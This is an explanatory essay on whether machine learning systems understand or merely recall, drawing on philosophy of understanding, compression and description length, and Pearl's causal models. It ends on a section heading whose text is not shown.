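# Understanding versus recall in machine learning

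## What is the difference between understanding a domain and recalling it?

Machine learning programs acquire a skill from examples, without a programmer writing out every rule. Such a program can reach a correct answer by recall or by understanding. Recall means returning the answer stored from a similar case, while understanding means computing the answer from what the program has learned about how the domain works. On familiar questions, the answers alone do not show which one the program used.

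Two systems for addition illustrate the difference. One is a table of 10,000 entries, the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. The other is a procedure: add the right-hand digits, and if the total reaches ten, take ten away and carry one to the next column; then move left and repeat. Both give correct answers when the numbers being added are below 100, but only the procedure can add 100 + 7. They also differ within the familiar range if a premise changes. Suppose people counted in eights, so that a column carried at eight instead of ten. Changing one number in the procedure gives the new answer to 27 + 5, which is 34. The table still holds 32, and nothing in it indicates which entries would have to change, or to what. Someone could add a second table for counting in eights, but it wouldn't cover counting in sevens.

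### How a neural network learns

Most of the systems in dispute are neural networks, and a neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The input arrives as a list of numbers (a picture 28 pixels square becomes 784 of them), and each layer of the network turns the list it receives into a new one:

xⱼ = σ(Wⱼxⱼ₋₁ + bⱼ)

Here xⱼ₋₁ is the incoming list, Wⱼ and bⱼ are numbers that belong to the layer, and σ is a fixed function, often one that replaces every negative number with zero. The Ws and bs are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time to bring the last layer's output closer to the right answers in the examples. The lists computed between input and output are called activations. Parameters don't change after training, but activations vary with the input, so researchers who want to know how a network reached a particular answer usually start with the activations.

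A language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training by next-token prediction uses a huge body of text and adjusts the network's parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which the network computes how much the activations at one token draw on the activations at each earlier token. After next-token training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means they train it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose such as answering questions.

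Recall is often enough to predict the next token, but not always. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, relay an example from Ilya Sutskever, who helped develop today's models. Predicting how a detective story ends requires some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in that particular plot, so guessing "the butler" is not enough. The example does not show whether training produces such a grasp.

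Developers check what a network has learned by testing it on examples held back from its training data. Memorisation is the rote storage of particular training examples, while generalisation is success on unseen examples by using regularities found in the training data. The same network design can do both. Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which networks perfectly fitted randomly assigned labels, which could only be memorised. Such networks still did well on new examples when trained with the real labels.

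A good test score is therefore evidence against pure memorisation, but it doesn't establish understanding, because test data normally come from the same source as training data. Performance can drop quickly under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training. Freeborn retells a small example that Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, published in 2018. Marcus trained a three-layer network on a few even numbers to output whatever number it received. The network got nearby even numbers right but produced nonsense for odd ones, so it had not learned the rule "repeat the input".

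Marcus's network lacked an adequate internal model, which is a structure inside a system that mirrors the states of a domain and how they change, and that the system uses to produce its answers. Many papers call this a world model. The carried digit in the addition procedure is a very small piece of one, since it stands for something true of the numbers and the final answer depends on it. Critics sometimes object that a neural network only fits curves, but this can't settle whether a given network has an internal model or has memorised its examples, because it describes both kinds of network equally well. Freeborn agrees that the description is literally true, since a network whose σ turns negatives into zero amounts to a great many flat patches joined at the edges.

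### What philosophers ask of understanding

The idea that answering what-if questions demonstrates understanding is older than the current debate about machines. Woodward (1997), a philosopher of science, argues that a good explanation shows both why an outcome was to be expected and how it would have changed under different conditions. Hitchcock and Woodward specify that the "if" refers to an idealised intervention, which affects the outcome only through the explanatory variable. For example, to learn how water affects a plant's height, one would water the plant more without also moving it into the sun.

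Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, argued that people primarily understand causal or similar relationships in the world, not propositions about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), he later compared the mental side of understanding to a "mobile" map, whose parts shift when a value changes. Suppose Z affects S, and S affects both R and X. A person who understands this arrangement can do more than repeat those statements from memory. They expect a change in Z to change R, and a change forced on R alone to leave Z, S and X unchanged.

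Alison Hills uses the term "cognitive control" for the ability to work with an explanation, such as by drawing further conclusions from it. In her example, someone accepts on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe assistance to the very needy, but has only a dim sense of how the two claims connect. This person has a correct explanation but can do little with it. The example applies well to language models, because their training text is full of ready-made explanations, and a model that produces a correct one may be recalling it.

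*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes Henk de Regt's account, in which scientists understand a theory if they can reason qualitatively about its consequences without calculating exact values. For example, someone who understands gases knows that heating a sealed tin will raise the pressure inside, without looking up any constants. A long record of exact predictions would not by itself meet this criterion.

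Some philosophers doubt that these abilities set understanding apart from knowledge. Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge needs abilities too. For example, I know that the traffic light is red only if I would also have got the colour right had it been different. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". Both are questioning whether understanding is a different kind of state from knowledge. We can still use what-if questions to tell a grasp of dependencies from a stock of remembered sentences, and Sullivan's traffic light example is itself a what-if case.

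### Freeborn's four conditions

These accounts had human minds in view. Freeborn wants one thin enough to apply to a machine as well. An agent S, he proposes, systematically understands a property p of a target system T to the extent that four conditions hold:

1. Some part of S, call it M, works as an adequate model of an aspect of T.
2. M tracks p systematically and has not simply memorised it.
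3. Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the elements of M with those of T.
4. S can use M to derive p, at least approximately.

Freeborn's worked example is a physics student with pen and paper and a sample of barium-137m, whose nuclei decay. The property is the number of nuclei left at each moment. The student's model is the decay law dN/dt = −λN, in which the rate of loss is proportional to the number remaining. The links match t to the laboratory clock and N to the expected number of nuclei, and a measured half-life fixes λ. Solving the equation then gives the number at any time, including times when nobody counted. A student who had only copied out past counts could do as well for those moments but could not derive the number at any others. The model is also false in detail, because nuclei decay at random and the equation gives only the average. Freeborn accepts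 this because by "adequate" he means good enough for the purpose.

The ban on memorising takes more work to pin down. Freeborn's test is to alter features that should make no difference to p and see whether the prediction holds:

p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω))

Here ω is a situation, π is an alteration from some chosen family, and p̂ is the system's prediction. For an image classifier, π might change the background or the lighting; for an algebra problem, it might swap the letters. Freeborn suggests also checking whether the system's description grows in step with the number of examples, as a table's does. He offers the test only as a necessary condition. It is not sufficient, because a system that gave the same answer to everything would pass. What-if questions test whether the answer changes in the right way when a feature that matters changes. Freeborn leaves causal understanding for later work,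 so Woodward and Grimm require more than he does here.

The links and the derivation must also belong to the system itself. In a language model, the links include the steps that cut text into tokens and turn output scores back into words. Freeborn counts such steps as part of the system only if they are fixed in advance, run automatically and contribute to what the system can do. If a researcher discovers afterwards that a network's activations carry some quantity, that is evidence about M, but it doesn't show that the system derives anything from M.

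John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, is a good test of the conditions. An English speaker follows a rule book that pairs Chinese inputs with Chinese outputs. Searle held that the person does not understand Chinese, and a common reply is that the room as a whole does. Freeborn's definition allows the whole room to be the agent. But if the book is just a list of pairs, the whole room also fails the conditions, because it contains only memorised answers.

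### Is understanding anything more than competence?

Some philosophers would discuss understanding without appealing to inner models. Robert Brandom holds that to understand mathematics is to have mastered its moves through practice, and that there is no "inner light" to wait for. Philipp Koralus says that competence is the part of the notion of understanding worth caring about. This position appeals to people who evaluate machines because they can measure performance.

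Queloz and Beckmann, who quote both, reply that competence and understanding are different kinds of property. Competence is a matter of what an agent succeeds in doing, while understanding is a matter of how the agent's mind is organised. Understanding is one of several possible sources of competence. Achilles, for example, wins fights mostly through reflexes, strength and endurance. The distinction is useful because robust competence, the kind that survives new conditions, is hard to observe. People see only a little of an agent's past performance, mostly under routine conditions, and two agents with the same record may differ in ways that matter for the next case. Queloz and Beckmann argue that people therefore use understanding as a proxy. People ask for the principle behind an answer, pose a counterfactual or set an unusually hard problem, and judge from the response whether the competence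 will carry over.

How much the two sides disagree depends on what counts as "competence". In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation up to some length. No question within that length would expose it. Anyone who equates understanding with competence must either accept that this machine understands or insist that real competence extends beyond any table. Queloz and Beckmann can readily deny that it understands, because they consider how it produces its replies. Nobody could build Block's machine, but testing real models raises a similar problem. Testers run out of questions long before they have covered a domain, and many of their questions may already be in the training data, which can include a large share of the world's text. The case for looking at inner organisation seems stronger for machines than for people. Queloz and Beckmann say that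 the outward signs are hard to fake "at least for human agents".

Sceptics doubt that language models have the required organisation. Freeborn lists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) among those who think such models mimic competence without grasping meaning. In his terms, this is largely a worry about the links between model and world. He thinks it confuses whether a language model understands language with whether understanding language gives it any understanding of what the language is about. He leaves both questions open and works with simpler networks.

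Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer argue from behaviour instead. In 2023 they called the unpredictable errors of AI systems, and their failure to generalise robustly, "key indicators of their lack of understanding". If understanding is what makes competence robust, brittleness is evidence against it, but how strong that evidence is depends on the errors. A system with a slightly wrong model should make regular errors that reflect its mistaken assumption, whereas Queloz and Beckmann expect erratic errors where there is no model. Freeborn proposes that networks often have a real but fractured understanding, which is reliable only in some parts of a domain. If so, failure in one part is weak evidence about the rest.

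### Understanding without consciousness

Here, understanding means having an internal model of a domain and using it to answer new and hypothetical cases. Recall means answering from stored training cases or their close neighbours, without using a model of how the domain works. Both are matters of degree, and one system can do both. Freeborn illustrates the degrees of understanding with astronomers. Tycho Brahe could interpolate between his own observations of Mars, and Freeborn credits him with a little understanding for this. Kepler went further by deriving the positions from an ellipse, and Newton went further still by deriving the ellipse from a law of force.

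This definition does not mention experience. De Regt argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift when they are badly mistaken. If the feeling is such a poor guide in people, its presence or absence in a machine would not show whether the machine can work out what happens when a premise changes. Freeborn's conditions require no conscious awareness, and *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) takes no position on sentience or consciousness. The essay warns against treating its criteria for machine understanding as tests to pass, because a model may be able to meet them without understanding.

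## When is compression a sign of understanding?

A table of sums grows with every pair of numbers it covers, while the procedure for adding by carrying digits stays the same length. Some researchers think this difference separates recall from understanding, and that understanding data means having a short description of it. This idea applies to language models because a network that learns to predict the next token is also learning to compress text.

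### Why predicting and compressing are the same task

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured the information in a message by how surprising it is. An outcome with probability P has a surprisal of −log₂ P bits. An outcome that is certain has 0 bits, heads on a fair coin has 1 bit, and a one-in-1,024 event has 10 bits. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the text's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

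Surprisal is also the length of the best possible code. Queloz and Beckmann use the example of a station that reports every hour whether it is raining. One binary digit an hour comes to 24 bits a day. If three hours in four are dry, the sender can instead use arithmetic coding. This starts with the interval between 0 and 1 and assigns the lower three-quarters to "dry" and the rest to "rain". The sender keeps the piece that matches the first hour's weather, divides it in the same proportions for the second hour, and repeats this for each hour of the day. After 24 hours, the width of the remaining piece equals the probability of the whole day's weather, and the sender transmits a binary number that identifies that piece. Identifying a piece of width P takes about −log₂ P bits, plus at most two. For a day with 18 dry hours and 6 wet ones, the surprisal is 19.5 bits.

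A better forecaster needs fewer bits to record the weather. Suppose rain always comes in six-hour bands, and any hour outside a band has a 1-in-20 chance of starting one. A forecaster who knows this needs 4.3 bits for the hour when the rain begins, none for the next five, and a small fraction of a bit for each dry hour. A day with one band of rain therefore takes under 6 bits.

On average, a forecaster who uses probabilities q in a world whose true probabilities are p pays the cross-entropy:

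H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) is the average number of bits used by an ideal code based on the true probabilities p, and no code can average fewer. The divergence D(p‖q) is the average number of extra bits used when the code is based on the wrong probabilities q. The sum of the two is the cross-entropy, which next-token training minimises. Language models are therefore already trained for maximum compression, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues pointed out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023).

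A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. If adding a letter to a file makes the compressed version k bits longer, one can treat 2⁻ᵏ as the probability of that letter. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, an ordinary file compressor, and had it complete half-finished pictures. The results were much noisier than a language model's.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that a compressor can be converted into an equally good predictor if it keeps its inputs in alphabetical order, so that earlier inputs get earlier codes. Converting a predictor into such a compressor adds at most 2 bits per sample. Without the ordering, the equivalence fails if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptographers believe. In that case, a compressor can shrink some data to the theoretical minimum even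 though every efficient predictor does badly on them. Arithmetic coding preserves order, so this failure doesn't apply to language models that compress with it, but other programs that compress well may not predict well.

### Counting the length of the model

So far the sender and receiver have shared the forecaster's probabilities for free. A fair count includes the cost of stating them. The description length of data D under a model M has two parts, and M compresses D only if

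L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model, L(D|M) is the number needed to state the data given the model, and L(D) is the number needed to list the data without a model.

Addition modulo 113 makes a good worked example, and researchers have trained networks on it to watch a rule replace stored answers. One adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and keeps the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each is one of 113 possible numbers and takes log₂ 113 = 6.82 bits, so the list comes to about 87,000 bits. This program in the language Python prints the same list:

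```
for a in range(113):
 for b in range(113):print((a+b)%113)
```

The program has 58 characters, or 464 bits at 8 bits each. L(D|M), the number of bits needed to correct the program's output, is zero because the program reproduces the table exactly. The receiver needs to know Python, but using a different shared language would change the bit count only by a fixed amount, however large the table.

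A learner who has memorised the table has an 87,000-bit model and saves no space. This is why Freeborn says that a system that merely memorises achieves no genuine compression. Compression can also be partial. A learner who has noticed only that a + b equals b + a can leave out nearly half the table and store the remaining 6,441 entries in about 44,000 bits. A learner whose rule gets 100 entries wrong can list the corrections, using about 20 bits for each position and correct value, and still needs only around 2,500 bits in all.

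Whether the program is shorter than the table also depends on how much data there is. Modulo 5, the whole table takes 58 bits, far fewer than the program. A rule shortens the description only if it covers enough cases, so the shortest description of a small set of examples can be a list of them.

### Large models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress data unlike anything in their training. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on text, to predict fragments of photographs and recorded speech, one gigabyte of each. In their main results, the photographs shrank to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0% (the abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%). PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%. Random data did not shrink, as expected.

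These figures leave out L(M). At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so with the model included, the "compressed" gigabyte is about 14,000% of its original size. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model should be counted because the recipient of a compressed file can't decode it without the network. The model's size matters less as the data grow, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats it as negligible over a large enough volume, which for a model like Chinchilla means terabytes.

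Smaller models can beat standard compression formats even when their own size is counted. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained transformers of at most 40 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio, then tested them on a gigabyte of data from new sources. By that measure, their best result on audio was 49% of the original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. The models failed to beat standard formats on kinds of data absent from their training. A small transformer that Delétang and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia shrank text to 17.7% of its original size but more than doubled the size of images and speech.

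Alice can also avoid sending the parameters. She and Bob start with identical untrained networks. Alice's network predicts the next piece of data, she uses that prediction to encode the real piece and sends the code, and both networks then train on that piece in the same way. The total message length is the sum of the surprisals plus the length of a short training program. A huge network can compress well by this measure if it learns quickly, so the number of parameters alone doesn't show that a network is a lookup table.

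Chinchilla had almost certainly never trained on the photographs, so it could not have been recalling them. It must have picked up regularities from the bytes it was given. But neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and a system can exploit that without understanding what a photograph shows.

### Do better compressors do better on tests?

Huang and colleagues compared 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured compression in bits per character on text newer than the models' training data. Average scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each area.

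Later work has extended and questioned the measure. *Information Capacity* (2025) divides compression gains by the amount of computation used and finds similar values for large and small models of the same family. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) applies the idea to whole systems that use search and other tools. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for treating computer code as a kind of natural language, although code has strict rules and no ambiguity.

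The correlation between compression and benchmark scores makes compression a useful overall measure of ability. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because remembering more facts can raise a model's benchmark score and also lowers the surprisal of new text that mentions those facts.

### The case for saying they are the same thing

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin made the strongest claim, that "comprehension is compression". Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of ideal learning machines, founded a prize for compressing a gigabyte of human knowledge. In the current form of the argument, Ilya Sutskever calls text a projection of the world and says that anyone who compresses it really well "must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it".

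A theorem supports them. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor S that averages the predictions of every possible program q, weighting each by 2⁻ˡ⁽q⁾, where l(q) is the program's length in bits. An average of this kind is at least as large as any single term in it, so for any data x,

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + l(q)

Let q be the laws of mechanics written as a 10,000-bit program. S's total surprisal is at most 10,000 bits more than q's, however many observations arrive, so the average difference per observation shrinks towards zero. An ideal compressor therefore ends up predicting as well as the true theory. No computer can run S, because it would have to run every program. The bound also covers only the data that arrive, so it doesn't guarantee good predictions about situations that never occur in the sequence.

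Daniel Wilkenfeld was the first philosopher to explicitly define understanding in terms of compression, in *Understanding as Compression* (2018). On his account, a person understands something to the extent that they have a compact representation of it and a process for getting useful information out of that representation. This definition requires more than compactness, because what counts as useful depends on what the person wants to do.

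### The stenographer and the astronomers

Queloz and Beckmann reject the claim that compression is the same as understanding, using the example of Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. A clever stenographer could rewrite the records in shorthand, abbreviating the terms that recur, and fit them into a much thinner book without learning anything about the planets.

They don't conclude that compression and understanding are unrelated. The stenographer did find a regularity, but in Brahe's notation. They call compression "promiscuous" because people can shorten the same records by exploiting different structures. The useful question about any compressor is therefore which structure it has found. A language model might have found any of several structures that shorten text: which words tend to occur together, the grammar of English, or some of how the world that people write about works.

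The history of astronomy shows that finding deeper structure can allow more compression. Brahe's catalogue listed positions on particular nights, so it grew with each new night of observations. Kepler compressed two decades of these observations into three laws: planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, they sweep out equal areas in equal times, and those further out take longer to go round. These laws reduce the record for each planet to a few numbers, such as the size of its ellipse and how stretched it is, plus small corrections. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation yield the same patterns and also cover moons, comets, tides and falling objects. Kepler's laws don't help predict tides, so Newton's laws give a shorter total description when the data include tides.

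These cases differ in how they handle new data. If astronomers discover another planet, they can use Kepler's laws to predict its path after a few sightings, while the shorthand only lets them abbreviate each sighting as it comes in. The shorthand would also have stopped working if Brahe had changed his notation, which would not have affected Kepler's laws.

A shorter model can also be harder to reason with. Logicians can replace "and", "or", "not" and the other logical connectives with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where A ↑ B means "not both A and B". This makes L(M) smaller but statements longer. "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and longer arguments become unreadable. Queloz and Beckmann grant that the discovery is a real insight into logic itself, but it doesn't help somebody reasoning about the weather.

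### Do people aim for the shortest description?

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 40 open language models group words with people's everyday categories, such as "bird" and "furniture". The human data came from psychology experiments of the 1970s and covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. For the models, the researchers took each word's embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to represent it, and used a standard algorithm to group nearby embeddings.

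The groups matched human categories well above chance. The models did much worse on typicality, which is how good an example of its category an item is; people rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. In most of the models that generate text, the closeness of a word's embedding to its category's embedding correlated with people's ratings at below 0.15. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT, an older and much smaller model that encodes text rather than generating it.

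Shani and colleagues then scored each set of categories by adding two costs:

I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their category)

The first term is the number of bits that the category C carries about the item X, the second is how spread out the categories are, and β sets the balance between them. A lower score is better, and the models' categories always scored lower than the human ones. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, whereas people keep "inefficient" detail because it helps them reason flexibly.

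The weak typicality results are more convincing than the score comparison, which put human categories at a disadvantage. The algorithm that formed the models' groups is designed to produce groups with little spread, and spread is one of the two penalties in the score. The study didn't test the claim about flexible reasoning, which draws on earlier psychology. It also required access to embeddings, which ruled out the closed frontier models of the time. The study measured how compactly a model groups words, not how briefly it can encode a text, so finding no clear link with benchmark scores doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues.

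### When the shortest description is a shortcut

A better count, using more data or a stricter penalty on the model, might resolve the stenographer's case, but even a perfect count can select the wrong regularity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a network that sorts photographs into water birds and land birds. Most water birds in the training photographs have water behind them, so the background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in training but not when conditions change. The background is also simpler to describe than feathers, beaks and claws.

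The expected description length of N labels is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus N times the average surprisal per label. Suppose a rule based on the background takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of surprisal per label, while a rule based on the bird takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The bird rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits per photograph, so an ideal compressor uses the background rule unless there are more than 2,500 photographs.

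More data doesn't always help. The photographs may also contain clues to where each was taken, and a still more complicated rule could combine these with the bird's features. If this rule takes another 10,000 bits to describe and saves a further 0.05 bits per label, it compresses the training data best once there are more than 200,000 photographs, but it may fail at a new location. Marty and colleagues therefore predict that the reliable rule compresses best only within a certain range of dataset sizes. They tested the theory on handwritten digits with added misleading colours and watermarks, and report that networks moved between features in the predicted order.

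More varied training conditions make compression more likely to reflect understanding. If water birds appear against many backgrounds, the background rule leaves more surprisal per label, so the bird rule compresses the data better after fewer examples. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) builds on a similar idea. When data come from several environments that share most of their mechanisms, a compressor needs to describe each shared mechanism only once, but must describe the differences separately for each environment. Compressing all the data together therefore favours regularities that persist across environments.

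The training data include only the environments that were sampled. For compression to count as evidence of understanding, the model must also keep surprisal low on data from changed conditions, including changes that didn't occur in training. Kepler's laws fit the planets' motions almost as well as Newton's do, but they can't predict the effect of doubling the Sun's mass because they don't include that mass. Newton's laws predict that a planet in an orbit the size of Earth's would then go round in about 258 days.

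## What must a system know to answer "what would happen if"?

We can use Newton's laws to work out how a planet would move if the Sun had twice the mass, because the laws state what a planet's motion depends on. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a general notation for such dependences. The notation shows what a system must know to answer a what-if question, and why predicting the data perfectly may not be enough.

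### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable it explains. The equation computes that variable from its direct causes and from a background variable, which stands for everything the model leaves out. The model also gives the probabilities of the background variables. Take a gardener's plants, where S is hours of sunlight a day, W is litres of water a week and H is millimetres of growth a week:

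S = U₁, W = S + U₂, H = 2W + 3S + U₃

The gardener gives more water to plants in sunnier spots. U₁ covers where the plants stand, U₂ covers her irregular watering, and U₃ covers soil and seed. As in a computer program, the right-hand side of the equals sign produces the left-hand side. Extra water makes a plant grow, but not the other way around.

An intervention replaces one of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. If a neighbour takes over the watering and gives every plant five litres, the equation for water becomes W = 5, while sunlight and soil stay as they were. Pearl writes this intervention as do(W = 5).

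Every intervention produces its own probability distribution over the variables, and a system relying on recall would have to store each one. Ten on/off variables allow 59,049 cases, because an experimenter can force each variable on, force it off or leave it alone. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) point out that a single causal model yields all of these distributions. For ten variables, that model needs only ten equations.

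### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Association questions concern what seeing one variable indicates about another, written P(y | x). If sunlight and the irregular part of the watering vary independently and by equal amounts, plants that receive one more litre grow 3.5 mm more on average, because the extra water usually comes with extra sun. Intervention questions concern the effect of setting a variable, written P(y | do(x)). Pouring on an extra litre adds only 2 mm, as given in the growth equation.

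Counterfactual questions concern a particular case that has already happened. Suppose one plant had 4 hours of sun and 5 litres of water, and grew 25 mm. How much would it have grown with only 2 litres? Pearl's method has three steps:

1. **Abduction:** infer the background variables from what happened. Since 25 = 2×5 + 3×4 + U₃, this plant's U₃ is 3.
2. **Action:** replace the equation for water with W = 2.
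3. **Prediction:** compute the result with the inferred background variables. The plant would have grown 2×2 + 3×4 + 3 = 19 mm.

If U₃ averages zero, a typical plant with that much sun and 2 litres of water grows 16 mm. The other 3 mm evidently come from this plant's good soil or seed, and abduction carries them over into the prediction. When several background values fit the observations, abduction gives each one a probability, and the prediction averages over them.

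Researchers who build internal models into AI systems have adopted the second level as a requirement. For example, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, requires a useful model to predict how the environment changes under intervention, not only how observations vary together. A program that generates realistic video can fail this requirement if it gets the hidden causes wrong.

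### The same data can fit opposite causes

Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, each value comes up half the time, and the two agree in 90% of cases:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 45% | 5% |
| X = 1 | 5% | 45% |

X could be a fair coin that Y copies with 90% reliability, or Y could be the fair coin and X the 90% reliable copy. Both models produce exactly this table. If Y = 1 means that a room is warm, for example, X might be a heater that warms the room or a thermometer that responds to its temperature.

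The models predict different results when someone sets X to 1. If X causes Y, Y is then 1 with probability 0.9. If Y causes X, setting X doesn't affect Y, just as moving a thermometer's needle doesn't warm the room, so the probability stays at 0.5.

Better compression would not help distinguish the two models. An ideal code needs 1.47 bits per pair of values under either model, and both models use the same two numbers, 50% and 90%. A system could therefore reach the lowest possible surprisal on these data and still have no basis for choosing between a heater and a thermometer. A few dozen trials in which someone sets X by hand would show which model is right.

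### The same experiments can fit different counterfactuals

Experiments have a blind spot of their own. Let X = 1 mean that a patient takes a drug and Y = 1 that the patient recovers. A doctor decides X by tossing a fair coin. U is another fair coin, which stands for the patient's constitution. Consider two possible drugs:

- An inert drug, with Y = U. Half of all patients recover, whatever they take.
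- A two-edged drug, with Y = X xor U, where "xor" gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Patients with U = 0 recover only if they take it, and patients with U = 1 recover only if they don't.

In a trial of either drug, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover. No other experiment on X and Y can distinguish the drugs either, because both always produce the same frequencies.

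Suppose Anna took the drug and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? If the drug is inert, abduction gives U = 1, and setting X to 0 leaves Y at 1, so she would have. If it is two-edged, 1 = 1 xor U gives U = 0, and setting X to 0 gives Y = 0 xor 0 = 0, so she would not. A larger trial would not help the doctors answer the question. They would have to find out what U is, perhaps by discovering a gene that divides the patients. Or they could assume that a patient's U stays the same from month to month and try Anna with and without the drug, but the trial gives them no reason to assume this.

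### The causal hierarchy theorem

Such gaps between the levels are normal. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022) proved this as the causal hierarchy theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. For almost every structural causal model, there is another that gives the same answers to all questions of association but a different answer to some question of intervention. There is also one that agrees on every intervention but disagrees on some counterfactual. "Almost every" means that if a model's probabilities were drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero.

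The theorem limits what data can establish without assumptions, regardless of the size of the sample or network. With some assumptions, however, observational data can answer many questions about interventions. For example, a botanist who already knows that sunlight is the only common cause of watering and growth can compare plants that get equal sunlight. Among those plants, an extra litre of water is associated with an extra 2 mm of growth, which is also how much growth adding a litre would cause.

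The theorem doesn't show that a language model, which learns only by predicting text, can never get beyond association. It concerns the variables in the sample, which for a language model are tokens, not drugs and recoveries. A medical article may report that doctors assigned a drug by coin toss and that half of each group recovered. The training procedure treats this as an ordinary string of tokens, but it describes the result of an intervention. A reader could learn whether X is the heater or the thermometer from a single sentence about what happened when someone set X by hand.

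A model that merely returns a published result is using recall. To predict the result of an experiment that nobody has reported, it would have to combine what it has learned about the mechanisms involved. Trial results in the training text could not settle what would have happened to Anna, however many there were, but an account of how the drug acts in the body might. In 2023, Zečević and colleagues coined the term "causal parrots" for language models that talk about causes without having a causal model. Some language models were already scoring well on tests of causal reasoning by then, and Richens and Everitt describe the explanation for those scores as disputed.

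### Does competence require a causal model?

The question so far has been what data allow a system to learn. We can also ask what a system must have learned if it performs well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could arise from direct interaction with the world, without internal representations. Those who think a model is necessary often cite a theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Their proof shows much less than the title suggests: the best regulator can follow a fixed rule that assigns a response to each state of the system, and this rule may assign the same response to every state.

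Richens and Everitt proved a stronger result about agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach a goal. If an agent's regret stays low under every distribution shift caused by a simple intervention on its environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's choices alone. The agent makes a decision and receives a payoff, and its regret is the amount by which its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. An intervention might fix a variable, add a constant to it, swap its values, or pick one of these changes at random with stated probabilities. The agent learns which shift has occurred but gets no practice under the new conditions.

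The coins X and Y show how the reconstruction works. Suppose an agent bets on Y without seeing either coin. A correct bet on Y = 1 pays 3, and a correct bet on Y = 0 pays 1. Before each bet, a referee announces that he will set X to 1, and that he will leave Y alone with probability q and otherwise set it to 0.

Let p be the probability that Y is 1 when someone sets X to 1 and leaves Y alone. A bet on Y = 1 then earns 3qp on average, while a bet on Y = 0 earns 1 − qp. The two are equal when q = 1/(4p), so as the referee raises q from 0, an agent without regret should switch its bet from Y = 0 to Y = 1 at that point. If X causes Y, then p = 0.9 and the agent switches at q = 0.28. If Y causes X, then p = 0.5 and it switches at q = 0.5. An observer who sees only the bets can calculate p from the switching point. Setting X to 0 instead gives a second probability, and if the two differ, X influences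 Y.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If its regret is at most 0.1, it can bet wrongly only where the two bets' expected payoffs are within 0.1 of each other. The observer can then locate the switching point only approximately. The estimate of p will lie between 0.82 and 1 if X causes Y, and between 0.45 and 0.56 if Y causes X, so the two cases remain distinct. In general, Richens and Everitt show that the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The reconstruction may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

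### What the theorem on robust agents assumes

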